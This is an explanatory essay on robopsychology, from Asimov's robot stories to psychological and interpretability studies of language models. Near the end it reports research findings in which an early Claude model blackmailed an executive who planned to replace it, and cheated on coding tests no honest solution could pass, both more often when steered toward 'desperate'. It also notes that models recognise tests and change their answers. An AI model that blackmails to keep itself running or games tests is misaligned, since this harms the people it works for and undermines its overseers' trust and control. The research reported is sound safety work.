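# Robopsychology: from Asimov's fiction to the psychological study of language models

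## What was robopsychology in Asimov's stories, and how do language models differ from the robots?

Robopsychology is the science of robot minds that the American writer Isaac Asimov invented for short stories published in magazines during the 1940s. Robopsychologists work out why a robot has behaved strangely and what it will do next. A few writers have since used the word for the study of real AI systems, especially language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots and AI agents. How well the word fits depends on how closely these systems resemble Asimov's robots. One large difference is that language models lack the known laws that are built into the robots' brains at the factory.

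### Susan Calvin, the Three Laws and the word

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects nine of the stories and joins them with new text in which a journalist interviews the robopsychologist Susan Calvin at her retirement. This new text also supplies her biography. She takes a first degree in 2003, studies cybernetics, and in 2008 joins the manufacturer, U. S. Robots, as "the first great practitioner of a new science", though Calvin herself gives the year as 2007 a little later. In her mathematical training, she learns to design robot brains on paper so that she can accurately predict their responses to a given stimulus.

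These are positronic brains, spongy globes of platinum-iridium about the size of a human brain. The physics is decoration. Positrons were a recent discovery when Asimov began, and a 1986 passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* page has him explaining that he chose the word to make the brains "science-fictionish". What matters for the plots is that every brain carries the Three Laws of Robotics:

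1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what human beings order it to do, except where that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, provided that this breaks neither of the other two laws.

The laws act more like forces than like a legal code, and most of the stories depend on this. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the strongest potential determines what the robot does. Designers can strengthen a law in a particular model, and an urgent order produces a stronger potential than a casual one.

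Asimov developed the laws over time. The magazine version of "Liar!" has a single "fundamental law" against injuring people. Asimov (1942) then set out all three laws, as "rules", in *Runaround*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* entry cites the phrase "Three Laws of Robotics" from December 1944 and a later "Zeroth Law" from 1985. The Zeroth Law forbids harm to humanity as a whole and outranks the other three.

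The word "robopsychology" is also older than *I, Robot*. It appears in *Liar!*, which *Astounding Science-Fiction* published in May 1941, nine years before the book. In the magazine version, the director of research calls Calvin the plant's "robopsychologist", and a mathematician says she had better stick to "robopsychology". Either word may have been used earlier. The same story is the earliest citation for "robotics", a much more widely used word, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

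### Three investigations

In "Runaround" the investigators are two field engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, and Calvin takes no part. The photocell banks that shield them from the sun on Mercury are failing, so they have sent a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. The positions Donovan has plotted for it form a rough circle around the pool. When the men get close, the robot is staggering and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

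Donovan thinks it is drunk. Powell asks him for the exact words of the order, and learns that Donovan gave it casually, which made for a weak Second Law potential. Powell also recalls that the makers had strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model. There is a danger at the pool as well, probably volcanic carbon monoxide, which attacks iron. Powell's explanation comes down to a simple balance. Let *O* be the strength of the order and *D*(*r*) the strength of self-preservation at distance *r* from the pool, rising as *r* shrinks. The robot advances where *O* is greater than *D*(*r*), retreats where it is smaller, and gets stuck where

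*D*(*r*) = *O*,

which is a circle.

They first try throwing jars of oxalic acid behind the robot. The heat turns some of the acid into carbon monoxide, and Speedy moves off, but it drifts back once the gas disperses. Powell realizes that they had only shifted the point of balance, which he should have foreseen from his own account of the problem. So he walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alone, putting his own life in danger. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. Donovan later sends the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in forty-two minutes.

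In "Liar!", a nastier story, a robot called Herbie can read minds because of an unknown fault among the 75,234 operations that go into making a positronic brain. Calvin's job is to study the robot and work backward to the cause. She is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe, and Herbie falsely tells her that Ashe loves her. It also lies to the mathematician Peter Bogert, telling him that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

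Calvin understands the robot's behavior only after Ashe mentions that he is about to marry someone else. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, and hurt feelings count as injury. Because this robot can read minds, it knows which answers will hurt and gives each person the answer they want. This also explains why it falls silent when Lanning and Bogert question it together, since either answer would hurt one of them. Language models also tend to give agreeable answers, though they can't read minds.

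Calvin then uses this explanation against Herbie. Both men want to know what went wrong in the assembly, and both would be humiliated to hear it from a machine. She keeps telling Herbie that either speaking or staying silent will hurt them, until the robot screams and collapses for good. The dilemma arguably works better in the book, where the First Law covers harm through inaction, than in the magazine version, which has a single law. In both versions, Calvin destroys the only specimen out of anger, and nobody finds out how the telepathy arose.

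"Little Lost Robot" (March 1947, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction) is the closest of the three to an experimental study. Technicians on a remote research base sometimes had to work briefly in weak radiation, and their robots kept rushing in to save them. The government secretly ordered a few robots built with only half of the First Law. These robots may not harm a person, but they don't have to prevent harm. A tired physicist swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same make. All sixty-three deny having worked at the base, so one of them is lying.

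Calvin interviews every robot, which takes five hours and gets her nowhere. Bogert's analysis of their wording and response times finds no anomaly. She moves on to staged situations:

- A weight falls toward a seated man and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. An ordinary robot has to leap forward, while Nestor 10 is free to stay put. All sixty-three leap, ten times out of ten, since the altered robot is copying the rest.
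- Calvin repeats the test with what the robots believe are deadly electric cables in the way. The ordinary robots should run to their deaths and Nestor 10 should stay in its seat. All sixty-three stay seated. One of them has persuaded the others overnight that a robot which dies on the way saves nobody.
- For the last test Bogert briefs the robots one at a time and they get no chance to talk. He warns each that lethal gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, who this time is Calvin. The rays are really harmless infrared. Ordinary robots of this make can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another. Nestor 10 can, because the technicians taught it physics. It sees no danger, expects the others to move, and takes two steps.

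The missing half of the law caused the trouble, but Nestor 10 gives itself away through something it learned on the job. Earlier in the story, when Bogert assumes that a robot cannot understand an insult unless the factory put the meaning in, Calvin snaps, "Original impressionment is not everything."

### What the investigators take for granted

The investigators in all three stories follow the same procedure. They already know which laws the robot's makers built in. When the robot does something puzzling, they work out what combination of those laws, at what strengths and in what circumstances, would produce the act. They then predict what the robot will do under some further condition, and test the prediction with a question or a staged emergency. This is more like finding a fault in a circuit than like therapy. As Powell says in "Catch That Rabbit", "Human disorders apply to robots only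 as romantic analogies." The robot in that story breaks down because commanding six subsidiary robots at once exceeds its capacity, and it recovers when Powell shoots one of them.

Calvin is less strict. She credits Nestor 10 with a superiority complex, and she explains the last test partly by the robot's pride, which made it forget how little the others knew. In "Escape!" she admits that robot psychology is "far from perfect", but argues that people can at least discuss it in qualitative terms, because humans built the brain according to human values. So the fictional science explains robots both by mechanism and by character. The two kinds of explanation coexist fairly easily because the laws underlie both. Calvin can talk about pride without having to wonder whether the sixty-two ordinary robots have a First Law.

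### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a very large mathematical function, and the values of its billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what it does. At first the weights are random. In pre-training, the first stage, developers break an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text itself supplies the right answer. If the network gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is

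loss = −log *p*.

With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Nobody writes rules of conduct during this process. All kinds of people wrote the text, so a network that predicts it well must continue a doctor's letter differently from a villain's threat. The resulting model can portray many personas, or characters it can sustain consistently in text, with no strong tendency toward any one of them.

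Post-training gives the model a default persona, the Assistant, with a recognisable manner and set of values. Developers typically begin by training the model on example conversations in which one party answers as they would like the product to answer. Then they have the model produce its own replies, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model trained to imitate raters, or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. The model retains other personas, which a suitable prompt can often bring out.

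Some developers write principles for their models that can look like Asimov's laws but work differently. Developers use these principles either in training, where they help decide which replies score well, or as text placed before a conversation. In both cases, developers still have to check whether the model follows the principles. A language model can recite the Three Laws perfectly because they appear many times in its training text, but this is not evidence that it would follow them.

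### What carries over

A fair amount of Calvin's method also applies to language models. She builds situations in which rival explanations predict different behaviour, rather than relying on what the robots tell her about themselves. She keeps her subjects apart once she realises that they have been conferring. She also allows for the possibility that a subject will recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, which is a concern with current models. Both she and Powell insist on the exact words of an order, and this seems even better advice for language models, since a chatbot's situation consists almost entirely of words. Modern researchers have some advantages over Calvin. She has only one Herbie, and her sixty-three robots cost thirty thousand dollars each. A researcher with access to a model can run it thousands of times from the same starting point, change one sentence, and run it again.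 With access to the weights, the researcher can also examine the network's internal activity, which is known as interpretability work.

Susan Calvin's deductions about robots do not carry over to language models. It may be reasonable at first to compare a chatbot that hesitates over a risky request to Speedy at the selenium pool, caught between helpfulness and caution. But Powell could look up the strength of Speedy's Third Law in the manufacturer's notices, and no such record exists for a language model. Its dispositions, the tendencies it shows across many situations, are a product of training and are stored in its weights. An investigator has to estimate them from behaviour, by counting how often the model refuses over many rewordings of the request, and the estimate may not hold for a kind of request that nobody tried. A contradiction also does not burn the model out as it did Herbie.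 The model goes on producing likely text, and may resolve the same conflict differently on the next run.

The difference is clearest when a prediction fails. When all sixty-three robots sat still behind the cables, Calvin continued to assume that ordinary robots had a First Law. She looked for something else that could have kept them in their seats and found the overnight argument. Someone who saw a language model fail to act in a similar scene could not assume such a law. The model might have taken the scene for a test, or a phrase in its instructions might have stopped it from acting. Its protective disposition might also have been weaker than earlier trials suggested, or might never have existed.

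## Who has revived robopsychology, and how is it practised on language models?

Hardly anyone who studies language models calls the work robopsychology. Writers after Asimov mostly used the word for the study of how people get on with robots. Its revival for the study of machine minds consists of little more than a journal article, a preprint and a few essays and blog posts. Research like Calvin's goes by other names, such as machine psychology and LLM (large language model) psychology.

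### The word after Asimov

Libin and Libin (2004), in *Person-robot interactions from the robopsychologists' point of view*, start from the finding that people treat robots as companions as well as machines. They were mainly interested in the compatibility between a person and a robot, and hoped to use robots in a kind of therapy. One project involved two robotic cats, Max and Cleo. The Robopsychology Lab at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, has a similar emphasis. Since 2018 it has studied how people experience intelligent machines and behave towards them, according to Ars Electronica, an arts and technology organisation in the same city. The lab's head, Martina Mara, and three colleagues won a prize in March 2026 for a paper on human-robot interaction, according to the university. This kind of robopsychology is more concerned with people's reactions to robots, such as Calvin's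 fury at Herbie, than with faults in the robots themselves.

Other writers have kept closer to Asimov. In *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1* (2012), Kuszewski used the word for her own job. She was a behaviour therapist who had treated autistic children before joining Syntience, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Its program began with no knowledge and learned from books. When the learning slowed or errors appeared, the robopsychologist looked for where it had gone wrong and changed the lesson plan. The machine is the patient here, although the work sounds more like teaching than diagnosis.

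Bátfai (2020), in *Hacking with God*, also wanted robopsychologists to study machines instead of humans, and thought questions about human-robot interaction were secondary. But much of his note is about a different project, a pictorial language based on formal logic. He hoped people might learn it through a computer game and use it to communicate with machines.

### The revival of 2025

In August 2025, Watson and Hessami applied the word "robopsychology" to current AI systems in *Psychopathia Machinalis*. They treat robopsychology as the diagnostic branch of machine psychology, related to it roughly as psychiatry is to psychology. They catalogue 32 disorders, modelled on psychiatric manuals, but insist that the psychiatric language is only an analogy. Some entries rename familiar faults, such as "Synthetic Confabulation" for a model making things up. Asimov's robot Herbie would probably fit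 "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which a system puts a user's feelings ahead of the facts. Live Science covered the catalogue in *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say*, and highlighted the proposal for "therapeutic robopsychological alignment", a sort of psychotherapy for AI. Watson and Hessami leave its effectiveness to future research.

They ran a small trial to see whether people could apply the labels consistently. Twelve colleagues read twenty short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, a rater picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, well above the 48% or so expected if all twelve had chosen at random. The chance figure is higher than one third because each rater's own vote helps decide which answer is most popular.

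Raters can agree on a label without explaining the fault. One of the incidents was a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Another was the faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Neither fault lay in a language model, yet the raters had to choose a disorder for both. To be of much use, a diagnosis from the catalogue would have to help people predict what a system will do next, as Calvin's account of Herbie helped her predict the robot's behaviour.

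The most explicit attempt to found a field under Asimov's term is *Toward Robopsychology*, a preprint dated 19 December 2025. Randolph and Randolph base it on two months of intensive collaboration with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which is both the study's subject and a co-author. They report creative work that nobody asked for, unprompted expressions of emotion, and ways of communicating that were specific to the relationship, and they say these behaviours "exceed programmed parameters". They also report that Claude's work improved and its behaviour grew more complex when it was treated as a partner instead of a tool, which they call "dignity-based interaction".

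This design cannot support the claims. A language model has no programmed list of behaviours to exceed, and we should expect creative and emotional writing from a model trained on many stories and confessions. Private habits of communication are equally unsurprising, since the model continues the text it is given, which may include a great deal of shared history after a long collaboration.

The claim about dignity is more interesting, and could be true, since wording affects what models do. But somebody who treats a model as a partner for two months probably also gives it fuller explanations and more feedback, either of which might improve the work. A better test would run the same tasks in a few hundred fresh conversations, randomly assign respectful or curt instructions, and have people rate the results without knowing which instructions were used.

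Another problem is that Claude is a co-author. Language models tend to be agreeable, so Claude's agreement with the analysis is not independent support for it. The preprint is best read as a set of case notes that may suggest experiments to others.

Other writers have mentioned Calvin without trying to revive her profession. The economist Alvin Roth mentioned her in a blog post, *Investigating human and LLM psychology* (2025), about papers in which language models play the games that economists use to study people. In one of these papers, Yutong Xie and colleagues try to learn about humans by varying the prompts to draw out the full range of human behaviour from the models. Roth remarks that such papers can also be read as evidence about the models' psychology. An earlier blog post, *The LLM Psychologist* (2024), is by someone who grew up wanting to be Susan Calvin. It traces the phrase "LLM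 psychologist" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February 2023.

### Machine psychology, LLM psychology and AI psychiatry

The name that academic researchers took up, "machine psychology", dates from about the same time. Thilo Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology*, first posted in March 2023, proposed studying language models with the methods of experimental psychology. By varying a situation and recording what the subject did, psychologists learned a good deal about people and animals long before they could observe a working brain. The same approach suits a researcher who can send text to a commercial model but has no access to its weights.

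Work called LLM psychology is looser, and borrows from the study of animals. Some researchers, like B. F. Skinner, measured animals' responses in controlled settings. Others, like Jane Goodall, spent years watching animals where they lived, and noticed things that nobody had thought to test. LLM psychology tries to combine the two approaches. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car, but gives way in one long conversation with a stranded driver. An observer can then copy the conversation and change one thing at a time, for example by moving the driver from a remote road to a city, making the plea calmer, or cutting the text by half. On a commercial service, the company may change the model or its hidden instructions without notice, so the same conversation may later go differently.

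Anthropic has used a third name, "AI psychiatry". In the summer of 2025, Field reported in *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, for the news site The Verge, that the company was hiring for a team of that name and had chosen Jack Lindsey to lead it. Lindsey was concerned that a model can slip into a different personality during a conversation or during training, for example by becoming excessively flattering. The word "psychiatry" is a little misleading if it suggests treatment through conversation, because Lindsey came from interpretability and the research Field described looked for traits in the network's internal activity. Machine psychologists who work only from behaviour have to rely on replies to prompts, and most of their skill lies in choosing the prompts.

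### How to design a test

*The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (Yax and Palminteri, 2026) sets out what this craft requires, beginning with attention to the model's "umwelt", a term from biology for the world as a particular creature perceives it and can act on it. An experimenter who ignores the umwelt may blame the subject for a fault in the test. For example, scientists once thought humans were far better than other primates at recognising faces, because they had tested the other primates mostly on human faces.

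A language model's umwelt consists of tokens, which *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) calls the model's "eye". A model may receive a word as one or two tokens that don't show its letters, so a model that miscounts them is not necessarily bad at counting.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can keep track of a false belief. Psychologists test this in young children with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it, and the right answer is the basket.

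A child can watch the scene acted out with dolls, but a text-only model needs it in writing, and converting it to text can change the task. If the researcher writes "Sally does not see this", the sentence points out a fact that the child had to notice unaided. If the researcher leaves it out, the model has to infer from the word "out" that Sally could not see. Both versions are acceptable, but they differ in difficulty, and a comparison with children's scores has to allow for that.

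The researcher next decides what a pass would mean. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against applying human definitions to models unchanged. Conscientiousness in a person involves effort and self-discipline, and a researcher can't assume that a model has either. The researcher should say which pattern of responses the test measures and choose a name that implies no more than that. The paper also points out that some questions measure only whether a model follows instructions. A model can do this by describing, when asked, how a very conscientious person would plan a week. In the Sally case, the modest claim would be that the model answers correctly when a character's information is out of date.

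The researcher should also replace the Sally and Anne story, because it appears in many textbooks and articles and a model may have learned the answer along with the question. New stories should keep the same structure, perhaps with a technician whose colleague moves a blood sample to another fridge. Changing only the names would not be enough, because a model can easily match a lightly disguised story to the original.

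Each story then needs several wordings. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents software for giving models psychological questionnaires, found that results depended strongly on the wording and order of the prompts. Psychologists have a related problem with human subjects, who pick up hints about what the experimenter wants. They address it partly by asking about the same thing in many ways, including some questions where "yes" points in the opposite direction. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) recommends this for language models, on the view that the average over many phrasings reveals a "psychological center of gravity". But an average alone doesn't show that a model has a disposition. If a model always passes on half of the wordings and always fails on the rest, its score of 50% describes neither half. The average should be called a disposition only if it predicts what the model will do with untried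 wordings.

Each wording also needs more than one run. The software usually draws each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a pass now and a fail a minute later. It is tempting to settle on one good prompt and run it a hundred times, but this is usually a poor use of a hundred runs. Imagine that a model's pass rate averages 70% over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from one wording to another. (These figures are invented.) If the researcher uses *k* wordings and runs each of them *n* times, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is

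√(0.20²/*k* + 0.17/(*kn*)),

where 0.17 is the average variance of a single run. One wording run a hundred times gives a standard error of about 20 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Twenty-five wordings run four times each bring it down to about 6 points, at the same cost.

Studies of motives and traits usually need behavioural evidence as well as self-reports, because a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour. Calvin's interviews in the search for Nestor 10 gave her only self-reports. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) collects both kinds of evidence. It prompts models to report their motivation when they receive a task, and separately measures how well they perform and how much effort they display.

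### From behaviour to an explanation

The last step is to work out what the behaviour is evidence for. Yax and Palminteri use a Bayesian framework, in which the researcher assigns a probability to each possible explanation, then revises it according to how well that explanation predicted the result. They point out that the framework doesn't depend on the kind of system under study, so it works for a child, a crow or a chatbot.

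Here is an invented example. A model has passed the original Sally and Anne test, and the researcher is considering two explanations. Under *competence*, the model can work out what a character believes. Under *memorisation*, it has only learned the answers to well-known stories. The researcher thinks them equally likely at first. A competent model would pass the famous story 90% of the time, since it might slip now and then, while a model that had memorised the answer would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability of competence is

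(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The pass makes the researcher slightly less confident that the model is competent. If the researcher had used a new story instead, a competent model would still pass 90% of the time, but a memorising model would have to guess and might pass only 20% of the time. The table adds a third case, in which the "new" story is so close to the old one that a memorising model passes 80% of the time.

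| Story used | Chance of a pass under competence | Chance of a pass under memorisation | Probability of competence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous story | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Close copy of the famous story | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| New story | 90% | 20% | 82% |

The competent model does equally well in every row, but a memorising model would probably fail the new story, which makes that story a better test. If the model being tested got the new story wrong, the probability that it is competent would fall from 50% to about 11%. For further evidence, the researcher needs another new story, because running the same one again adds much less than the first run did. If some accident of wording led a memorising model to the right answer once, it would probably do so again.

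The calculation also covers only the explanations that the researcher put into it. A model might pass by following a crude rule, such as always naming the place where the object started. This rule gives the right answer for Sally, the blood sample and any other story with the same structure, so a hundred more of them would not expose it. A story in which Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble would expose it, because the right answer is now the box and the rule still gives the basket. But the researcher has to suspect the rule before writing that story, and is likely to do so by reading many of the model's answers, including some that weren't needed for any experiment.

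## What have psychological studies of language models found?

Language models describe themselves fluently, but their descriptions have so far been poor guides to what they do. Researchers have had more success measuring or changing a model's internal activity. The evidence comes from a handful of studies. Anthropic carried out or published several of them on its own models, and others used models that are now well behind the best.

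### What models say about themselves

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist, promised each model that it would be safe and supported, and asked questions from a list written for human clients. Each model then answered about twenty psychological questionnaires.

The models described their training as a life story. Gemini compared pre-training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and the next stage to an adolescence with strict parents. Grok described hitting "invisible walls". ChatGPT was more guarded, and talked at length about having to refuse the people it was meant to help. Claude refused to act as a client and said it had no feelings.

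One of the questionnaires was the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more suggests moderate anxiety, and 15 or more suggests severe anxiety. The researchers gave the test in two ways, and most models scored very differently on the two versions.

| Model and mode | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
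| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they saw all of it, and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. This fits a wider bias towards socially desirable answers. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, cite earlier work in which models scored unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Post-training is a likely cause of the bias, because it rewards pleasant and composed replies. But the bias doesn't explain why Gemini's scores moved away from the healthy end when it saw the whole test.

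Recognising the test doesn't fully explain the scores either. The revised version of the study, from July 2026, reports 525 further sessions. In 100 of these, the researchers gave the GAD-7 one question at a time and varied the interviewer's manner. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with a therapist who asked the model to restate each answer in a more balanced way. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero when the instructions invited the model to say it had no feelings. Yet the model could name the test when asked afterwards in all 100 sessions.

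The warm interviews cast the model as a therapy client, while the neutral ones cast it as a "respondent", so the difference in anxiety scores may come from the role rather than the warmth. A separate experiment varied role and warmth independently and counted themes such as shame, punishment and fear of replacement. Casting the model as a client increased the count, while warmth, if anything, slightly reduced it. That experiment didn't include the anxiety test, but it suggests that the role matters more than the tone.

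The results of different questionnaires also conflicted. All three model families scored fairly low on neuroticism in a general personality test, but some of the same models reported extreme worry on another scale. In people, worry is a large part of neuroticism, so the scores probably don't reflect a single trait of the kind the tests were built to detect.

The models' stories were more stable than their scores. When the researchers put every question in a fresh conversation, the total number of themes fell by only about 4%, so the models weren't just elaborating on their earlier answers. The number also didn't detectably fall when the researchers told a model halfway through that its history involved no shame or punishment. Nobody had suggested to the models that training was traumatic. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models share a stable pattern of response, organised around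 the tension between being useful and being judged and constrained, but they do not claim that the models suffer.

The pattern seems real, but less surprising than the quotations suggest. The count of themes included plain references to training and limits, which every chatbot has. The interviewer asked about recurring fears, failures, an inner critic and "the people who evaluate or rely on you". A model trained on descriptions of how chatbots are made has little else to draw on for its answers, and it can take their tone from the many human confessions in its training data.

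The stories are not memories either. Gemini described a "100 Billion Dollar Error" as having changed its personality. The error was a mistake about the James Webb telescope in a 2023 advertisement for Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and Google's parent company lost roughly that much in market value. Gemini 3.0 did not exist at the time and presumably got the story from the news.

### A psychiatrist's view of Claude

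A later Claude model did take part in something like therapy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist, who spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model. Each conversation lasted four to six hours in total, split into half-hour sessions. The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, which means encouraging the patient to say whatever comes to mind and looking for hidden conflicts in it.

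The psychiatrist found that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control and no sign of psychosis. The main concerns were loneliness, a lack of continuity between conversations, uncertainty about identity and a compulsion to earn its worth by performing well. The last concern resembles the responses that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini gave in therapy sessions.

The psychiatrist also wrote a test that is easier to repeat. It uses 400 emotionally charged prompts to try to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial, and another 75 prompts serve as controls. Another Claude model scored the answers. Defences appeared in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Opus 4. The newer models may be in some sense better adjusted, but it is equally possible that Anthropic has become better at training models to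 write answers that score well under a clinical scoring guide.

The 20 hours of conversation are hard to weigh as evidence because they produced one clinician's reading of one model, and a second clinician might have reached a different view. Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for behaviour are hard to predict. The model's answers may also partly repeat a document used in its training. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that held 259 interviews with two early versions of the same model, found that its statements about itself closely matched a section of Claude's constitution. Anthropic sets out in this document how Claude should think and act, and uses it in training.

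### Questionnaires compared with conduct

Han and colleagues tested whether models behave as their questionnaire answers suggest. They first compared six models that had only been pre-trained with post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and on most traits their answers varied less from run to run. Their self-reported traits also correlated much as they do in people. For example, post-trained versions that reported more conscientiousness also reported more self-control.

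The researchers then took twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- For social bias, it matched names associated with different groups to good or bad words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed the answer and stated its confidence again.
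- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion attached.

Research on people gives an expected direction for most of these links between a trait and a task. For instance, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, where guessing would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better, with 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

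The model-by-model figures are limited because they compare different runs of the same model, and post-training has made the questionnaire answers vary less between runs. Scores that barely change can't predict much, so a comparison across a few hundred different models might find a stronger link.

A further experiment is harder to explain away because the scores changed a great deal. Han and colleagues instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose so much that each standard-deviation increase in it multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by about 37 or more. For sycophantic behaviour, the equivalent figure was between 0.95 and 1.4, where 1 means no relationship. At least in this task, the models described an agreeable character without acting like one. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable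 effect on risk-taking. The study didn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and may be more consistent.

Prompts seem to change behaviour more than this in economic games, where Yutong Xie and colleagues elicited the full range of human play. The two results may be compatible, because an instruction to care about fairness bears directly on how to divide a sum of money, whereas an instruction to be agreeable doesn't settle whether to abandon a moral opinion. But if a model can be prompted to play like almost anyone, its prompted play is little evidence of how it would play without the prompt.

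### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked past the words of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined its internal activity. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. Then they ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. For each emotion *e* they calculated

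*v*(*e*) = (average activation over stories about *e*) − (average activation over all emotions).

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is a vector, or direction in the space of possible activations. At any token, they can measure how far the network's activity points in that direction.

A vector like this might only respond to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers had a user mention taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2026), a separate study of emotion in language models, addressed the same concern by using input texts without emotion words.

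The more important experiments used steering, in which the researchers added a small multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it worked and looked for changes in behaviour. In one test, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

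Steering also affected serious misconduct. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. When Sofroniew and colleagues pushed the early version's activations towards "desperate" by 5% of their typical size, it used blackmail in 72% of trials. Pushing them towards "calm" by the same amount eliminated the blackmail.

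The pattern was similar in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers steered the model strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". In some of these runs the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

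Pushing a network in an arbitrary direction might disrupt its behaviour, so the differences between emotions matter. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, which rules out a simple effect of bad mood. A moderate push towards "angry" increased it, but with a stronger push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. These results are roughly what one would expect from the labels, although some of the opposite results would also have been easy to explain.

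None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and may return to tracking Claude's own part in the conversation when the story ends. The researchers found no lasting mood in the network's activity, but they did find that the concept of desperation helps determine what the model does. In *how emotions affect llms*, Stanford's Luo Lab took the experiments as a sign that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models.

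### Drift from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona. They studied three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and also as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

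*a* = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation in the other roles).

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *a*. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it is the Assistant. The researchers checked this by steering models along the axis. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant, told it that it was a debugger and asked its name, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

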